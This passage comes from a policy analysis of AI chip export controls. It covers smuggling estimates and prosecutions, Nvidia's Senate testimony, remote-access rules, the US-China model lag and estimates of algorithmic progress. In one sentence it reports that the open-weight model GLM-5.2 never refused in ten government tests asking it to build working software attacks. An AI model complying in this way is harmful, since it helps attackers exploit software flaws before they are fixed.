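| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, total through 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models and that about half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell series. Court papers and market reports support this assumption.

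The three estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model closely follows the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, for example, the mistake would affect all three.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate also depends heavily on the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations, which account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in its database. Hao Global, the one case in which Epoch AI cites a plea deal for the number of chips that reached China, involved only 1,776 H100s.

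### The Supermicro case

Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other men, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme began around 2024 and that the men used a company in Southeast Asia to hide the Chinese customers, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

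The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment, unsealed on 8 December 2026, that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Shao runs a Chinese electronics company that, according to the court documents, has links to the Chinese military. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* reports that the defendants allegedly shipped the real servers to China and sometimes left dummy servers in their place for inspectors to find. Liaw also allegedly pressed Supermicro's compliance staff to review suspicious orders faster. In one text message he urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly.

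The dummy servers show that an inspector who only counts servers can miss a diversion. A signed reply from each chip would have been much harder to fake.

The evidence has not yet been tested at trial, but Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is a fugitive, and Shao is believed to be in China. Supermicro says the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it is cooperating with the government.

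Sun's plea is good evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China. The $2.5 billion figure covers servers that went to the intermediary. The March indictment specifically put only $510 million worth in China, from shipments in April and May 2025, though prosecutors also alleged that most of the intermediary's servers ended up there. Epoch AI therefore models the amount that reached China as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

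Even the smallest figure, $510 million, paid for about 29,000 H100-equivalents if it bought the same mix of chips as the rest. A single buyer who received all of them could have done the 10^26-operation training run from the earlier example in 100 days.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 chips as possible diversion. It allows for anywhere from none to all of them having gone to China, since the uncounted chips could be in storage, in transit or at an unlisted site.

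The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, well before it acted in public, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The blacklisting covers seven companies in three countries and makes it very hard for them to get American technology. It is based on a "significant risk" of diversion and doesn't state that any occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

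In the December indictment, prosecutors go further and allege that Megaspeed presents itself as a lawful cloud provider while helping to move Nvidia's chips to China, Gulf News reports. They also accuse Shao of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating the servers' shipment to China. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal investigation. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations, as they do most of those in the Supermicro case.

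The new charges also make Epoch AI's April estimate less certain. Epoch AI believed at the time that Megaspeed and the intermediary in the Supermicro case were different companies with different suppliers, so it added their chips together. If some of the same servers appear in both cases, the total is too high. But if Megaspeed received Supermicro servers on top of the imports that Bloomberg counted, there is no double counting, and the amount diverted on its behalf may be larger than previously thought.

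### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang's position on Megaspeed changed during the first week of December 2026. In his opening statement to House investigators on 1 December, he wrote that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips to China. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, observes that the second statement covers only what Huang believed at the time, so it could remain true even if investigators found that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

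Huang was more direct about smuggling in general, telling the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman, 2026). He added in his written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

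This admission carries some weight because it goes against Nvidia's commercial interests and Huang's earlier denials, which CBS News recounts in *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. He gave no quantities, so his testimony supports the claim that smuggling exists but doesn't narrow the estimates.

He is a less reliable witness on Megaspeed, because he has acknowledged an affair with one of its former executives. Some American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors haven't accused Huang or Nvidia of taking part in the alleged scheme, and the attorney general has said he has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

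### Compute rented abroad

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, because American rules generally allowed such rentals when Epoch published it. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman referred to reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work on AI models (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

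A November rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aims to stop companies from getting around export controls through data centres in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies to compute for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries.

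The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,980 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore low enough to cover a frontier-scale rental in one place. To rent 29,000 H100s without exceeding it, a customer would have to use at least 39 data centres. Under the rule, sites networked to work as a unified whole are also counted together, which could include sites that jointly train one model.

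The rule is harder to enforce than to calculate because it applies only if the exporter knows about the Chinese customer, who may be hiding behind a shell company. It also regulates the supply and transfer of chips, not their rental, so it is harder to apply to chips already in a data centre. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but much less so for an owner content with the chips it has.

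Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are disputable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so its details may still change.

### China's own chips

Smuggling counts also exclude the chips China makes itself, though the two supplies may be similar in size. Chinese companies have delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to the Tom's Hardware figure cited earlier. If each were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B, which is a little over a third as fast as an H100, together they would equal about 600,000 H100s. This estimate is rough because some of the chips are faster than the 910B and others are slower.

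Controls on chipmaking machines are meant to limit China's production of advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, has to make advanced chips with older lithography equipment. SMIC can expose the same layer of a chip several times, but this is slower and produces more defects. The controls still allow a large trade in older machines. China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales by value in 2025 without buying any extreme ultraviolet models, so its share of the older ones was higher.

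High-bandwidth memory is another constraint, because its three main suppliers are outside China and American export rules also cover it. CXMT, a Chinese company, has grown quickly in ordinary memory, but high-bandwidth memory is considerably harder to make.

The November rule is also meant to stop Chinese designers from using foundries outside China. A foundry already has to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and the rule gives it fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Because there are few foundries and they have a lot to lose, controls on them are easier to enforce than controls on thousands of chip buyers.

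China's domestic chip production is especially important for hardware enforcement because a chip designed by Huawei and made by SMIC will contain only the controls that China accepts. A smuggled Nvidia chip could at least contain a location check or an expiring licence that Nvidia had built in.

### Which actors can get enough chips

The evidence is strongest against the claim that export controls can deny a major state the hardware for a large training run. Even Epoch AI's lowest figure, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is ten times the 29,000 in the example. The chips were spread out, since many buyers ordered only a few hundred at a time, but if the allegations about the Supermicro shipments are true, one network can move tens of thousands.

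The controls probably still explain part of China's shortfall in AI compute, though nobody can say exactly how much it would otherwise have bought. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's AI compute, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025, excluding what its companies rented abroad. That is about a tenth of the world's total and only slightly more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone could use.

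The restrictions also made the chips more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that black-market prices are up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the 29,000 H100s in the example would cost as much as $1.1 billion to $1.45 billion instead of $725 million. A large company might reconsider a project at that price, but a government that saw superintelligence as a matter of national survival would probably pay.

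Authorities have been better at detecting chip diversion by companies than at preventing it. Intermediaries such as those in the Supermicro case can be caught because they have offices, bank accounts and employees who may confess. But the alleged scheme had been running for about two years when prosecutors brought charges, and some of the chips may have been training models throughout that time. An indictment also doesn't recover the chips.

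The criminals in these records are mainly traders. The cases in Epoch AI's database involve brokers, front companies and, in one instance, a college student with a few chips. None involves a criminal or terrorist group assembling a frontier-scale cluster for its own use. This is only weak evidence that no such cluster exists, because the database covers only chips going to China.

The better reason to doubt that a terrorist group has enough chips for a large training run is that it would also need a lot of power and would have to keep the run secret. A smuggler can make money by selling a few hundred chips without ever turning them on. Chinese buyers can run theirs openly because their own government doesn't forbid it. A terrorist group would also need a government that let it run the chips, and a government willing to do that could build the system itself.

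## Comparisons of AI models built with and without free access to chips

At the end of 2025, China had about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and smugglers had supplied roughly a third of that. Recent estimates put Chinese models about one to eight months behind American ones. The gap should be larger if chips matter as much as advocates of hardware enforcement assume.

Epoch AI has tracked the gap between American and Chinese models since 2023 with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Through the end of 2025, an American model always held the top score, and the best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese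 model it had evaluated at that point, in April 2026.

### From test scores to months

Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese score on that date and counting back to the last day when no American model had beaten it by more than one point. At the end of 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had one of the best Chinese scores, at 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored about 147 on 16 April, so the lag on 31 December was about eight and a half months.

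CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its ability scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI found V4 Pro most similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

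News reports often give the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the gap has closed "almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives Stanford's figure as 2.7%.

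These percentages compare scores, and a small difference in score can represent a long lag between models if the test has become too easy. V4 Pro got 97% on a set of competition maths problems and GPT-5.5 got 100%, but these results don't show how the two would do on harder problems.

The score gap and the time lag can also change independently. When an American company releases a much better model, the score gap widens immediately, but the lag grows by only a day. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, trailed closed models by an average of 8 points and four months. Epoch AI also says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about seven months.

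### Why the tests disagree

Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included private tests, which are harder for developers to train for. On one private test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

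Estimates also vary for Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. It tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular chatbot ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) put K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, but at 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 reads it as a measure of everyday usefulness. K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

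CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model, from June 2026. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

| Chinese model | Basis of comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | 2 |
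| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, all subjects | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |

All these lags are measured between public releases, which probably makes the Chinese companies look closer to the American ones than they are. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and scaling01 thinks American companies generally spend longer on safety tests. But testers can also understate a foreign model's ability. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for it. The lag seems to be roughly four to eight months for general ability and much shorter for some kinds of programming.

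### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Both sides of the argument over export controls cite DeepSeek. The company released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. R1 came close enough to the best American models to alarm investors, and DeepSeek had reported a very low training cost for V3.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips, to comply with the October 2022 rules. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on all 2,048 chips, and would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

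DeepSeek states in its report that this sum excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the weaker versions for China. If so, the V3 run used about 4% of them for two months. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had also bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the controls began.

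Critics of the controls conclude that DeepSeek learned to manage with fewer chips because of the shortage. Supporters reply that the H800 was legal until October 2023, so V3 is evidence of a badly written rule, and that the widely quoted price covers only the final training run of a much larger project. They are right about the price, but their reply doesn't help a regulator who wants to stop a training run, because the final run was small. Epoch AI puts V3's training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the 10^26 in the earlier example. Fewer than 1,000 H100s could complete such a run in 100 days, and a threshold of 10^26 wouldn't apply to it.

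DeepSeek's 2026 models have done better on price than on catching up with American models. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. China Daily reported that V4.1 Flash became the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese developers may be aiming for low prices and wide use. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies are racing to reach as many users as possible.

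### Training on Chinese chips

All of this leaves open how well Chinese companies could do without Nvidia. Huawei reported in April 2025 that it had trained a model called Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion weights, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. The training data came to 13.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total was:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

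That is about three times as much as V3 needed, so Ascend chips can support a large run, but they haven't been easy to use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training while keeping Huawei's chips for inference. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said in an interview that domestic chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

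According to Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 newer Ascend chips. Even if each were only as fast as the old Ascend 910B, together they would equal more than 50,000 H100s. In theory, that is enough to complete the 10^26 run in under 60 days. Huxiu adds that limits on manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and packaging still restrict the supply of such chips.

### Research, training and serving customers

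Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Feith, an American supporter of the controls, says leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also publicly called chips their major constraint. In October 2026 China Daily reported that Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University and a founder of Z.ai, thinks China still has to catch up in high-end chips.

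Executives have an incentive to blame a chip shortage when their company is behind. Their remarks are more useful when they specify what the chips are for, because a company can have enough for one purpose and too few for another. In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, and that the growing need was for inference. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on the next generation.

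Moonshot's experience fits both accounts. Shen (2026) reported on 20 July, in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, that the company had stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of announcing Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to serve more people. Huxiu describes research and customers competing for the same chips. By October, some subscribers paying 199 yuan a month were complaining that a few complex tasks used up most of their allowance. Any company with a suddenly popular product can run out of chips, so the pause is weak evidence about export controls in particular. Moonshot had nevertheless trained K3, by far the largest open-weight model at the time, and it released K3.1 Pro three months later.

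The shortage of chips for serving customers has been the most visible, but it does the least to prevent a dangerous system. It reduces the number of copies a company can run and the income that pays for later models. But the model already exists by then, and if its weights are open, people with spare chips elsewhere can run it. A shortage of chips for research matters more because the developer can try fewer ideas. It is also the hardest to observe from outside, since companies rarely publish how much compute their failed experiments used.

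### How much of the lag the controls explain

Nobody can compare today's China with a China that had free access to chips. There is also no good baseline from before the controls, because Epoch AI's data start in January 2023, three months after the first rules took effect. The rules changed repeatedly, as the previous section described. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, legally bought the H800 and later the H20, rented compute abroad and bought smuggled chips. Chips also stay useful for years, so a model released in 2026 may depend a good deal on chips bought in 2023.

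The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed while the chip controls have been in force. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, says it shrank from two or three years to two or three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Epoch AI's figures show a smaller change, from 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, to about eight and a half months at the end of 2025. The narrowing could mean that the controls don't work, or equally that Chinese companies would have caught up completely without them.

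Some companies with free access to chips have done worse than Chinese companies without it. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5. Meta, which owns far more AI chips than DeepSeek, released Llama 4 Maverick about two weeks later and scored 132.7. The French company Mistral scored 134.9 in May with Mistral Medium 3. But the United States as a whole has stayed ahead, with about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute against China's 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites.

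Money is another plausible reason for the American lead. Caixin Global reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States, while Alibaba, one of China's largest investors in AI, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. Brookings attributes the compute shortage at Chinese start-ups to both export controls and limited capital. The two are hard to separate because controls raise chip prices, and investors may hesitate to fund a company that can't be sure of getting chips.

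The effect of talent is less clear. The United States has long attracted and kept foreign researchers, but Lohn says that recent American policies have driven some away and helped China's recruitment. Beijing's own decisions also contribute to China's chip shortage. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that, according to the US commerce secretary, China hadn't bought any of the chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it. Lohn thinks the Chinese government accepts shortages for now to build up its domestic industry.

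Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, narrows the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accused Chinese developers of using it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents it as part of an effort to get around a large and growing deficit in computing power. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the whole industry accepts the technique. Distillation could be hiding part of the controls' effect, so the delay they caused may be longer than the lag that Epoch AI and CAISI measure. It may also be much shorter, if money and Beijing's choices explain most of that lag.

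### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics also argue that the controls are self-defeating in the long run, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Those sales fund better Huawei chips, which carry only the controls that the Chinese government accepts.

Defenders of the controls reply that the Chinese government wants domestic chips whatever the United States does. The United States partly tested this in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese buyers get just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The Chinese government reportedly let in only some of the foreign chips and sometimes made buyers purchase domestic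 ones as well. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales would temporarily relieve China's shortage without changing its push for self-sufficiency.

Beijing's caution is good evidence that selling more chips now won't make China dependent on Nvidia again. It is weaker evidence that the controls never mattered, because it may be a reaction to four years of American bans. Critics of the controls could be right about their past effects even if lifting them would no longer help.

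### Using the time

For most dangerous abilities, the lag between American and Chinese models is also roughly how long it takes before anyone can download a model with the same ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking four months after Opus 4.6 came out. It never refused in ten of CAISI's tests that asked it to build working attacks on software. Companies therefore had about four months to fix the flaws Opus 4.6 could find.

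For superintelligence, the more useful measure is how long Chinese developers would need to reach the current American level. scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap and estimates it from the trend in Chinese scores. On that trend, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, in about March 2027. The gap is therefore about 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. If American companies had paused development in April 2026 to work on safety, they would have had about that long before a Chinese company caught up, or somewhat longer if Chinese developers rely on learning from newer American models.

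Eleven months could be enough to test a model thoroughly or begin negotiations with China, but it is much too short for building controls into new chips. Petrie and Aarne expect such controls to take at least 3.7 years to reach enough of the hardware used for frontier AI.

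## Measurements of how much compute a given ability needs

A limit on chips stops a developer only while the remaining chips are too few for the job, and the job keeps getting smaller. Better training methods and better data reduce the compute that a given ability takes, a trend that researchers call algorithmic progress. If the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

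Here C₀ is the compute that the ability took at the start. With a halving time of 8 months, two years contain three halvings, so an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take:

10^26 × 2^(−24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer would then need about 3,600 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. With both changes, the price of the necessary chips would fall from $725 million to roughly $54 million over the same two years.

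The 8 months in this example is close to the best-known early estimate, a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes it to a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two other early figures, 6 and 7½ months. The three figures agree partly by luck, because one of the other two was a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and the other came from the prices of running models. Newer estimates range from 2 to 18 months.

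### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's ability A rises with the logarithm of its training compute C:

A = k × ln(C) + b

The number b stands for the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of:

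e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, because it depends on only 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures a model's ability by how long a person would take to do the tasks it can complete. It estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year, but its estimate of the effect of compute comes from only two model families.

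The highest estimates of how fast the required compute falls come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development. Scher used the simplest method. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, Scher found the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls by a factor of about 60.

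Scher counts models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones, which Ho and colleagues leave out of their main estimate. Scher's choice is better for studying proliferation, because followers can learn that way. But some of Scher's trend lines pass through very few models, and one shows the compute needed falling 30,000-fold in a year. A commenter objected that xAI had used an extravagant amount of compute for Grok 3, which makes the models that later matched it look too efficient. Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 and still got a median reduction of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold. A comparison of two models from Alibaba also suggests fast progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and did better.

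Two groups ran experiments instead of comparing published models, and found much slower progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Together, the inventions they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the factor of 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate savings. The 2024 study had implied a reduction by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

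Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. If that trend continues up to the size of 2023's training runs, the total saving would be 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of those runs.

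In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest data reduced the necessary compute 12-fold, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the whole period. Patel and Han think larger runs would show bigger gains from design, because many of the improvements were meant to make large runs possible.

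Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews most of this evidence and estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The last column of the table applies each rate to the training run that needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Halving time | H100s needed two years later |
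|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 18 months | 12,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1× | 11 months | 6,600 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 2,400 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 4.6 months | 800 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 290 |
| Scher, median | 16× | 3 months | 110 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 2 months | 8 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. The small experiments cover only the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later stages such as training to reason step by step. Scher's figures include those stages and everything that followers learn from leaders, but also any tuning to do well on popular tests. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year rather than 60, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

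Scher's question is the right one for a regulator worried about followers. His low estimate is more believable than his high one because it is a median, which a few odd models affect less. Even the slow rates are a problem for controls that have to last a decade. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.1 a year, the run would need about 17 H100s after ten years.

### Old abilities for many, new ones for a few

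*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of increasing compute efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given ability. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

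In one hypothetical example, three groups with different compute budgets gain access to "Capability X" at different times. At first nobody can reach it. As methods improve, the largest owners of compute get it first, then medium-sized companies, and eventually individuals. By then the largest owners have moved on to abilities that nobody else has.

The compute used for the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer with a fixed number of chips therefore falls further behind the leaders every year, even though it continues to reach higher levels of ability.

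In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyze 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best early model and the best late one. But the compute needed to reach one modest fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

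The formula also shows how much time a chip control buys against a follower. If a follower can get only B of the C₀ that an ability takes today, the wait is:

t = h × log₂(C₀ ÷ B)

If a control limits a developer to a tenth of the chips the ability needs today, it delays the developer by one year at Epoch AI's rate, under which the compute needed falls tenfold a year. The delay is about three years at the rate of Gundlach and colleagues, and less than seven months at Scher's highest rate. Each further tenfold reduction in chips adds the same delay again, so a long delay requires drastically tighter controls.

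This calculation assumes that progress helps small and large developers equally. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, small developers gain much less from new methods, and a chip shortage holds them back more than the formula suggests. A shortage could also slow the search for better methods, since a method that matters in a large run may look useless in a small one. Epoch AI finds this argument plausible but incomplete. Models improved a good deal in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily.

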